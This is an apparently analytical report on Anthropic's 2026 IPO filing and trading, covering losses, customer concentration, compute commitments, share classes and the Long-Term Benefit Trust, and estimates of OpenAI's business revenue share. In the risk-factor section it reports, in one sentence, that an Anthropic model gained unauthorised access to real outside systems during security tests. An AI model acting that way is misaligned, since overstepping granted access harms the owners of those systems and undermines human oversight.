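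The loss does reflect a real cost to other shareholders, who own less of the company once the notes convert. In the example, the company gave up shares worth $4 billion for $1 billion. But it agreed to that exchange when it borrowed the money, so the later charge is a poor guide to how the business performed in the half-year. Similar charges made up $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025, as Dina reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). Amazon's notes converted into shares when Anthropic listed, so they will not cause further losses of this kind.

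The net loss includes about $7.7 billion of other costs outside the operating business, besides the note charge and the operating loss. Anthropic's operating result is much more useful than its net loss for comparing the company with OpenAI.

### How much a few customers matter

Businesses paying by usage accounted for about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue. Including business subscriptions would raise businesses' share further. Anthropic is therefore much more clearly a business supplier than OpenAI, even if OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from organisations.

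Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. In August 2025, two customers supplied about 30%. Losing a major customer would now take away a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue than it would have then, but far more money.

Many more customers now spend heavily. Over the year to September, more than 11,900 spent at least $100,000 each, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting the revenue from those who left. This is evidence that customers expanded their use, but coding agents first became reliable during that year, and few customers can increase their spending ninefold again.

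Anthropic has begun to offer lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, Kahn reports. That was less than one quarter's revenue at its sales rate then, and a small fraction of what Anthropic had promised its suppliers.

### The computing commitments

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in future purchase and lease commitments in its amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for computing and supporting infrastructure. The October filing had left the total blank, so readers added up the contracts. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn at as much as $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic was still signing contracts, and the total rose by $5.5 billion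 between the amendments of 2 and 10 November.

The largest contracts give Anthropic very different rights to leave:

| Contract | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud, through July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon cloud, through April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
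| Microsoft cloud, through May 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Capacity on Google-designed chips, delivered 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | The amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions |

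Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion under its three cloud contracts, "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it must generally pay the difference. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that the money becomes due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so Anthropic pays later if a data centre is late.

Anthropic also plans to lease more computing capacity directly, in data centres that partners build and run for it, under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Most such leases do not yet appear as debts in Anthropic's accounts, because US accounting rules require companies to record a lease on the balance sheet only once it starts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data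 Center Hub, 2026) found that by 30 June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Of the total, only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Its cash could cover any shortfall, even without its IPO proceeds. Later payments will be harder to cover. Another $381 billion is due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. To keep computing costs at about half of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $235 billion a year, three and a half times its third-quarter pace, even if it bought no computing beyond what it has already ordered.

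Amodei defended this kind of commitment at a conference in December 2025. He said that Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows how much demand there will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, revenue may not cover the bills. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. How cautious this plan is depends on the forecasts, and Anthropic has little history to base them on. Its growth has so far exceeded most predictions.

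Ordering too little computing capacity proved expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. It could run short again in 2027, because SpaceX can cancel its contracts with Anthropic on the same notice as Anthropic can. At full delivery, these contracts would cost Anthropic $3.1 billion a month, which is more per quarter than it spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX could withdraw the last of this capacity by the end of May 2027. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depends on suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or can end early, and Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of it to come due by September 2027. If SpaceX withdrew first, Anthropic might have to return to the expensive short-term market.

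### Amazon and Google as owners, suppliers and sellers

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both also supply Anthropic with computing, and their cloud marketplaces, together with Microsoft's, bring in nearly half of its revenue. Amazon and Google also use Anthropic's models and sell competing models of their own.

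Each has put in money and promised more:

- Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and offered a further $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and other conditions.
- Amazon bought about $5 billion under an agreement signed in April and offered a further $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing milestones.

Critics sometimes call such arrangements circular, because a supplier gives money to a customer that then spends it on the supplier's products. That money appears to cover only part of Anthropic's spending. Google's $30 billion is about a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic must pay for Google's cloud, and Amazon's $20 billion is less than a fifth of the minimum for Amazon's. Customers or other investors will have to supply the rest. Still, the financing depends on conditions that Anthropic is most likely to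 miss when its business is weak and it most needs the money.

Amazon and Google cannot vote on general matters with their non-voting shares in Anthropic. Their agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each can waive its own limit, which probably explains how Amazon came to own more than 12%.

The cloud companies have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it orders. Amazon also had the unusual right to recover $6.2 billion of older loans by withholding payments it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its contracts to put pressure on Anthropic. But a supplier that wanted to could apply more pressure by delaying capacity than by voting against a director.

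### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
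| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares carry the sole power to appoint directors.

The founders' single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares together, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, the seven own about 10% of the company, judging by the share numbers he gives. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but they would keep the Class F vote after doing so. Anthropic told investors that buyers of Class A shares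 should not expect their votes to change the result of a shareholder decision.

Two rules limit the founders' power. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a majority of public shareholders could decide the question. The Class F share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

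Such arrangements are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control, so this does not prove that founder control improves results.

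Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of the four needs further approval. The founders control the general vote, which decides the other three. Since the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, the trust's directors could in principle remove Amodei against the founders' wishes.

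The trust has five seats, and four trustees were in place at the time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Neither shareholders nor the founders elect them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. There is support for his view in the trustees' main careers. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees, but none of the four is known chiefly for work on it. But trustees can hire advisers, and a trustee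 who is independent enough to resist the company may be more useful than one who understands its models but defers to its founders.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust has less power than its board majority suggests. OpenAI's staff reversed the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders and staff could do something similar with their votes. That would protect the company from a reckless trust, but the trust could not reliably restrain the company if its founders and staff were united against it.

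### Liability, politics and the danger of AI

The risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's more than 300 pages. American companies list risks at length partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed. The section's length is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the business is, and the specific incidents are more useful.

Anthropic disclosed that during security tests its model had gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the company. Such incidents raise the question of who pays when an agent causes harm. A chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only if a person follows it, but an agent can delete files, send payments or enter a network directly. Anthropic's contracts can limit what its customers may claim, but they do not bind third parties, such as a business whose systems a customer's agent breaks into. Courts have had little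 chance to decide how to divide blame among the developer, the customer and the person who gave the instruction.

Insurance can cover only part of that risk. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few involving AI agents. They also rely on most policyholders not having an accident on the same day, but thousands of businesses may use the same version of Claude, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Anthropic's shareholders would bear any losses that its policies exclude or that exceed the policies' limits.

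Some customers misuse the models deliberately. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policies. If that range held for the first nine months, those customers brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over that period. Stricter enforcement would reduce harm but also lower Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic's safety positions also carry a political risk. The company is in a legal dispute with the US Department of War, which labelled it a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after it refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label can also lose Anthropic business outside the department, because military contractors may avoid its products. But Anthropic also warned that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt it had abandoned its values.

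More broadly, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down the danger of its own technology. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, only briefly and in the passive voice. In his view, the company also treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He finds this especially troubling because, as he reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns that it would lose to rivals otherwise.

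In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside its hopes for an "age of miracles". Few companies have put anything comparable in a prospectus. But six weeks before the filing, Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written publicly that the industry must slow down, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic would not slow its own work alone. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore strongest on emphasis, because an investor could learn from the prospectus that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible but would get a weaker sense of urgency than from Amodei's own writing.

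Anthropic made one of its warnings more specific in the amendment of 2 November, after Mowshowitz had published his review on 28 October. It said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it could bring additional safety requirements into force. In June, Altman had given his staff the same possibility, that AI might soon greatly speed up AI development, as a reason why OpenAI might be better off private.

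## November 2026: does business supply most of OpenAI's revenue?

Anthropic discloses in its prospectus how much of its revenue comes from businesses. OpenAI has published no accounts, so outsiders can check Brockman's claim that business customers supply most of its revenue only against what he and other executives have said at other times. Their figures suggest that business supplied about half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter as a whole, and a little more than half by the end of September. Brockman was probably right, but the margin is so small that a different definition of a business customer could reverse the answer.

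### What executives have said since 2024

In October 2024 Friar said consumer subscriptions made up roughly 75% of OpenAI's business. On 8 April 2026 OpenAI published *The next phase of enterprise AI*, a note by Denise Dresser, its revenue chief at the time. She put the enterprise share at more than 40% and expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year.

Friar told shareholders on 14 August that revenue from business customers had already overtaken revenue from consumers. She said that consumers had supplied 60% of revenue and businesses 40% at the start of the year, and that business sales had since sped up more than the company had forecast, according to a person at the meeting whose account appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Axios reported the same month that business was only on track to pass half of OpenAI's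 revenue by the end of the year, which may have been the older target.

On 10 November, six days after Brockman spoke in Napa, Friar said in an interview that business and consumer customers each supplied half of OpenAI's revenue. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, credits the interview to the Wall Street Journal. 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) gives a fuller account. Both articles are in Chinese.

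| Period | Business share | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 25% | Friar, at the time |
| Not specified | About 30% | Brockman, looking back in November 2026 |
| Start of 2026 | 40% | Friar, in August 2026 |
| Early April 2026 | More than 40% | Dresser, at the time |
| Mid-August 2026 | More than 50% | Friar, at the time |
| Early November 2026 | More than 50% | Brockman, at the time |
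| Third quarter of 2026 | 50% | Friar, on 10 November |

Brockman's 30% fits best in 2025, between Friar's figures for late 2024 and the start of 2026. It can't be the share for last summer, which was already above 40%. The two latest statements are harder to reconcile with Friar's remark in August. If business was already ahead by August and kept growing faster than consumer sales, it should have been clearly ahead by November, yet Friar described an even split. She may have been rounding, or describing the quarter as a whole.

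None of them defined "enterprise". Dresser used the word in a note that covered Codex, the API and agents for whole companies, so it probably includes all of these as well as staff subscriptions. Sales through partners count only as far as OpenAI receives a share of them. Several kinds of customer could fall on either side:

- A freelance programmer may pay for an individual ChatGPT plan and use it mostly to run Codex for clients.
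- Small firms sometimes buy ordinary consumer subscriptions for their staff.
- Advertisers are businesses, but they pay to reach people who use ChatGPT at home.

Counting advertising as business revenue could be enough to push business's share above half. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI's advertising revenue was approaching $1 billion a year, which is 2% of the company's annualized revenue in September. If business's share were 49% without advertising, it would be 51% with it.

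### Testing Brockman's figures

Brockman said that annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter and that the enterprise business doubled. Those figures don't show that business supplies most of OpenAI's revenue, because that also depends on the share it supplied before the growth.

Suppose OpenAI had $100 of annualized revenue at the start of July, $40 of it from businesses. By the end of September, the total is $170 and business revenue is $80, or 47%. In general, a starting share *s* becomes 2*s*/1.7, so business must have started at 42.5% or more to reach half.

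The answer changes if business revenue somewhat more than doubled. According to Friar's figures, enterprise annualized revenue rose 32% in July and the total rose 20%. Three months at that pace would multiply business revenue by 2.3 and the total by 1.73, which is close to the growth OpenAI reported for the quarter. Axios also reported in September that business sales "more than doubled". The table compares the two cases, keeping total growth at exactly 70%.

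| Business share at the start of July | Share at the end of September if business doubled | Share if business grew 2.3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 41% |
| 40% | 47% | 54% |
| 42.5% | 50% | 58% |
| 45% | 53% | 61% |

If business started at just over 40% of revenue, the level Dresser reported in April, it would therefore still supply less than half after exactly doubling, but more than half after growing by a factor of 2.3. Faster growth in total revenue raises the starting share needed for a majority. OpenAI told investors that annualized revenue rose 77%, not 70%, and at that rate business revenue that exactly doubled would need to have started at just over 44% of the total to reach a majority.

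Growth in October is unlikely to have pushed business past half of OpenAI's revenue before Brockman spoke on 4 November. According to Landymore, the Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier. If total revenue did not change, business's share could rise only if consumer revenue fell, and Brockman said that consumer sales were still growing.

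He would be right if OpenAI reported gross revenue. If business supplied half of the $50 billion that OpenAI reported for September, it brought in $25 billion. The gross figure of $70 billion includes another $20 billion of sales through partners, which OpenAI doesn't receive. Nearly all of those sales are probably to businesses, so business would supply $45 billion of the $70 billion, or 64%.

### Why revenue rose 70% by one measure and 50% by another

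OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from $6.7 billion in the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the figure, citing a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI had given investors the figure on a call on 10 November, and Friar confirmed it in her interview the same day.

Annualized revenue grew faster because it reflects only the latest pace of sales. A customer who signed up in mid-September added a full year's payments to annualized revenue but only two weeks' payments to the quarter's revenue.

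The published figures fit together fairly well when set out by month:

| Month in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Where the figure comes from | Sales in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $28 billion | Worked back from September's figure and growth of 77% | $2.3 billion |
| July | $34 billion | June's figure plus the 20% growth that Friar reported | $2.8 billion |
| August | $40 billion | Friar and Brockman, in the middle of the month | $3.3 billion |
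| September | $50 billion | OpenAI, to investors | $4.2 billion |

The figures for July, August and September add up to $10.3 billion, close to the $10 billion that OpenAI reported. No change in accounting is needed to explain why the two growth rates differ.

Friar had told staff about the acceleration on 29 July. According to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, she said that annualized revenue in July had already exceeded the second-quarter total. She was probably comparing increases, since a yearly figure is nearly always larger than a quarterly one. July added almost $6 billion of annualized revenue, while 18% growth in the second quarter had added about $4 billion.

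Accounts of the growth over a full year differ slightly. Bloomberg's source, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), said revenue had risen nearly threefold. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which also cites Bloomberg, puts the increase at about 2.6 times.

### What Friar's figures imply

Friar gave enough detail on 10 November for a better test than Brockman's figures allow. She said that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and that consumer revenue had risen 20%. If *b* is business revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars, then:

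2*b* + 1.2 × (6.7 − *b*) = 10

This gives *b* = 2.45. Business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion, and consumer revenue from about $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion. The business share rose from 37% to 49%, which is consistent with Friar's statement that the split is now even. With business and consumer revenue growing at these rates, business would have supplied more than half of the total only if total revenue had risen by more than 50%, and it rose by slightly less.

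But a second-quarter share of 37% is too low if Dresser was right that the share exceeded 40% in early April. Rounding could explain the discrepancy. If business supplied 40% of revenue in the second quarter and then grew by 93%, which many executives would call doubling, it would have supplied 52% in the third. Friar's figures are too coarse to show whether the third-quarter share was 49% or 52%.

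Friar and Brockman could both be right, because she described the quarter and he may have had the latest monthly sales in mind. Business revenue was growing much faster than consumer revenue, so its share was almost certainly higher in September than the average for the quarter. At July's growth rates, a share of 40% in June would have risen to 44% in July, 48% in August and 53% in September.

The consumer half also looks plausible on its own. Friar said that OpenAI had passed 100 million consumer subscribers, twice the number it reported in February. Consumer revenue of $5.1 billion over three months comes to about $17 a month for each of 100 million subscribers. That is a little below $20, the price of one plan, which makes sense because some people pay for cheaper plans. The $17 figure is rough because advertising supplied part of the revenue and the average number of subscribers over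 the quarter was below 100 million.

### What drove the increase

Friar credited the growth in business revenue to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, a platform through which companies use OpenAI's agents. Brockman mentioned new contracts, including a partnership with the bank JPMorgan Chase, 24matins reported. He also said many companies still doubted a year earlier whether OpenAI was serious about serving businesses.

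OpenAI also made "aggressive price cuts", which Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times lists among the reasons for the recovery, along with better models and a greater focus on agents. Lower prices make the doubling of revenue a stronger sign of demand. If the average price fell by 20%, for example, customers had to use two and a half times as much for revenue to double.

But price cuts may also make the new customers less loyal, because a customer who changes supplier to save money can do so again when a rival becomes cheaper. In August, Friar told shareholders that businesses had stopped encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible and had begun to compare what they paid for each useful result. OpenAI responded with lower prices and a model that it said was 54% more efficient at coding tasks.

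Friar expects cloud companies to bring OpenAI more business in 2027. She said Anthropic's success had shown her how well selling through several of them could work, and that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held OpenAI back. Under net reporting, OpenAI's revenue would rise by less than customers' spending.

### OpenAI's business revenue compared with Anthropic's

Anthropic still sells far more to businesses. In the first half of 2026, businesses that paid by usage supplied about 80% of its revenue. If that share held in each quarter, and OpenAI's business revenue was what Friar's figures imply, the two compare as follows:

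| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses paying by usage | $9.2 billion | $13.6 billion |
| OpenAI, all business revenue | $2.5 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue as a multiple of OpenAI's | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Gap | $6.8 billion | $8.7 billion |

OpenAI's business revenue grew faster than Anthropic's in percentage terms, but OpenAI fell further behind in dollars. Its business revenue doubled from a small base, while Anthropic added about $4.3 billion in a quarter that commentators described as a slowdown. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that Anthropic's total revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. OpenAI's total revenue grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, but from a much smaller base.

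The comparison slightly understates Anthropic's lead because it leaves out business subscriptions. But it overstates the lead by a larger amount if both companies are measured by OpenAI's method, which excludes the cloud providers' share of revenue. Excluding that share would lower Anthropic's total revenue by 6% to 10%. Its third-quarter business revenue would then be roughly $12 billion to $12.5 billion, still about two and a half times OpenAI's.

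The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would be smaller if measured by customers' spending. If Microsoft and other partners were selling $20 billion a year of OpenAI's technology that OpenAI does not count in its revenue, businesses were spending up to $5 billion more a quarter on it. That would bring their quarterly spending on OpenAI's models to almost $10 billion, or nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's figure. OpenAI earns little or nothing from those sales, but they show that its models are more popular with businesses than its revenue suggests.

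### Card payments and surveys

Outside measures mostly put Anthropic ahead on spending and OpenAI ahead on number of users. They differ because one large company can spend more on a coding agent than thousands of small firms spend on chat subscriptions. OpenAI (2026) says its products reached more than two million businesses in August, twice as many as a year earlier. If all of them were paying, they would have spent an average of only about $800 a month each in the third quarter.

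Ramp, the corporate card company, publishes an index based on card and invoice payments by tens of thousands of American businesses. The index counts a business as an AI company's customer in any month it pays that company anything. By April 2026, more of these businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI.

Payment records are more reliable than people's recollections, but Ramp's customers include unusually many technology firms and start-ups, which tend to adopt coding agents early. The index also counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends millions. It misses models that companies buy through cloud providers, and those purchases make up nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Thrive Capital, one of Ramp's investors, is also a large investor in OpenAI, but that gives Ramp no obvious reason to favour Anthropic.

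In November 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies. From their answers and its own market model, it estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models through APIs, and OpenAI 27%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits when customers and other investors believe that Anthropic is ahead. The estimate also leaves out staff subscriptions to ChatGPT, one of OpenAI's strengths. Still, the companies' own revenue in 2026 also shows Anthropic ahead, and by a wider margin.

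OpenAI led Anthropic in developer surveys in 2025. More than 49,000 people answered that year's survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of those who said which language models they had used in the past year, about four in five named OpenAI's GPT models and just over two in five named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Respondents could choose several models, and someone who had tried a model once counted as much as someone who used it all day. Respondents were also volunteers, many of them regular visitors to the site, and Stack Overflow has had a commercial partnership with OpenAI since 2024.

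These results all predate OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter of 2026, and the developer survey and Menlo's estimate also predate most of the growth in coding agents. The results help explain how Anthropic gained its lead among businesses, but they can't confirm that OpenAI has begun to win customers back. The best evidence that it has is still OpenAI's own statement that its business revenue doubled, but that revenue would also grow if customers added Codex while keeping Claude Code.

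## November 2026: Anthropic lists first

On 10 November, the day OpenAI told investors about its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic announced the price range for its IPO. It offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. Six weeks earlier there had been talk of almost $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Parekh, 2026). That figure fell to $1.5 trillion, and after the midterm elections on 3 November large investors pushed for a valuation closer to $1 trillion.

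The Democrats' gains in those elections had set off a sharp fall in AI shares, because investors feared stricter regulation and closer scrutiny of data centres. The Nasdaq index lost 5.5% that week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was also in turmoil, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left soon afterwards.

Anthropic seems to have hesitated over the terms until the last moment. On the evening of 9 November, banks received a version of the filing with about 867 million shares at $70 to $80. Within hours, Anthropic said the pricing details were inaccurate, and the version it filed the next day was about $5 billion smaller at the top of the range. Parekh mentions a Wall Street theory that the first version looked set to beat SpaceX's record. The theory fits the figures poorly, because neither version of the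 public offering would have reached SpaceX's $85.7 billion, even with the underwriters' option, and both would have passed it if the private sale alongside the IPO counted.

### The $26 billion private placement

Seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, at whatever price the public paid. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Because the sum was fixed, they received 313 million shares at the final price of $83, down from the about 333 million they would have received at $78.

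Google's part was about $10 billion. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) gives this as 135.1 million shares, the number $10 billion would buy at $74, the middle of the range. At $83 it would buy about 120 million.

The seven received Class N shares, which carry almost no votes. Anthropic did not register the sale with the SEC, so the buyers must normally wait at least six months before reselling to the public. In return, they got a large block of shares without competing for them.

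Before the roadshow began, the placement had secured more than a fifth of the money Anthropic eventually raised. It is less useful as evidence that the price was right, because all seven buyers make AI chips or rent out computers that run on them. They gain when Anthropic has more to spend on computing, even if its shares do badly.

### The part for individual investors

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The usual share is 5% to 10%. At the offering's final size and price, 20% came to 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion.

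People who received these shares could sell them at once, but some brokers penalize customers who do. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) lists the rules. If customers sell within 15 days, Fidelity bars them from further IPOs, for six months the first time and permanently the third. Robinhood may block those who sell within 30 days, while Schwab had no such rule for Anthropic. These penalties reduce selling in the first weeks, which temporarily supports the price.

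### How $83 became $119.5 billion

By Sunday 15 November, investors had ordered almost seven times the number of shares on offer, Dina reports. Those orders would be worth about $450 billion at the top of the price range. Real demand was probably much lower, because investors in a popular IPO often order more shares than they want, expecting to receive only a fraction. It was still enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the size of the offering.

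On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and enlarged the offering to 980 million shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, $17 billion more than the original offering would have at $78. About $12 billion of the increase came from the 155 million extra shares and $5 billion from the higher price.

The underwriters then used their whole option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing notice of 20 November, Anthropic (2026) gave the final share numbers, from which the proceeds follow:

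| Part of the sale | Shares, millions | Proceeds at $83, billions | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the main offering | 956.4 | $79.38 | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares | 23.6 | $1.96 | The sellers |
| Underwriters' option | 147.0 | $12.20 | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313.3 | $26.00 | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440.3 | $119.54 | |

Anthropic itself therefore took in $117.6 billion before fees. It did not name the existing holders in either notice, but Dina (2026) describes them as co-founders in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. If so, the seven founders sold about 1.4% of their combined holding.

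News reports immediately called Anthropic's $81.3 billion a record, although SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June. SpaceX's figure probably includes the underwriters' option to buy extra shares. With that option included, Anthropic's figure is $93.5 billion, which is the record by either method.

Because the shares were trading well above $83, the banks used the option to buy all 147 million shares from Anthropic instead of in the market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) points out that this removed a possible source of demand. Two trading days later the shares closed below $83, a price at which banks still short of shares would have had a reason to buy.

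That buying might have slowed the fall but would hardly have stopped it, since 147 million shares are about 6% of the number traded by 3 December. Anthropic would also have raised $12.2 billion less, because the banks would have paid other shareholders instead of the company.

### The first two weeks of trading

The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. They reached $115.10 before closing at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The S&P 500 was down 1.5% during the session, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Debut Rally Fails to Lift Wall Street as Oil Climbs* (2026). The next day Nvidia and AMD each lost more than 13%, and Anthropic fell 8.5%.

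| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | About $88.90 | +7% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 25 November, lowest trade | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

The figures for late November come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December the shares set a record of $124.17, then dropped almost 8% within minutes of the opening, according to a Chinese market report, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

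The price swings this much partly because few of the company's shares trade freely, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), also in Chinese. The public bought 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, about 8.5% of the total. A fairly small group of investors can therefore change the company's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars when they buy or sell.

Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, on 21 December. Funds that copy the index must then buy the shares whatever the price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates that these funds will buy roughly $6 billion of shares. At the 3 December price, that would be about 50 million shares, equal to 4% of what the public bought in the IPO.

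### Why the reported valuations differ

On Anthropic's first day of trading, Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gave a valuation of $2 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave one a third lower. Both were correct. Euronews used the opening price and Bhuiyan the closing price, but this explains only a 13% difference. The rest comes from how many shares each counted.

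The smaller count includes only shares that already exist. The larger one, called fully diluted, adds shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, mainly through employees' stock options and restricted stock. Dividing the published valuations by the share prices gives about 13.2 billion existing shares and 18 billion in all.

| Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
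| $78, top of the range | $1.03 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83, offer price | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
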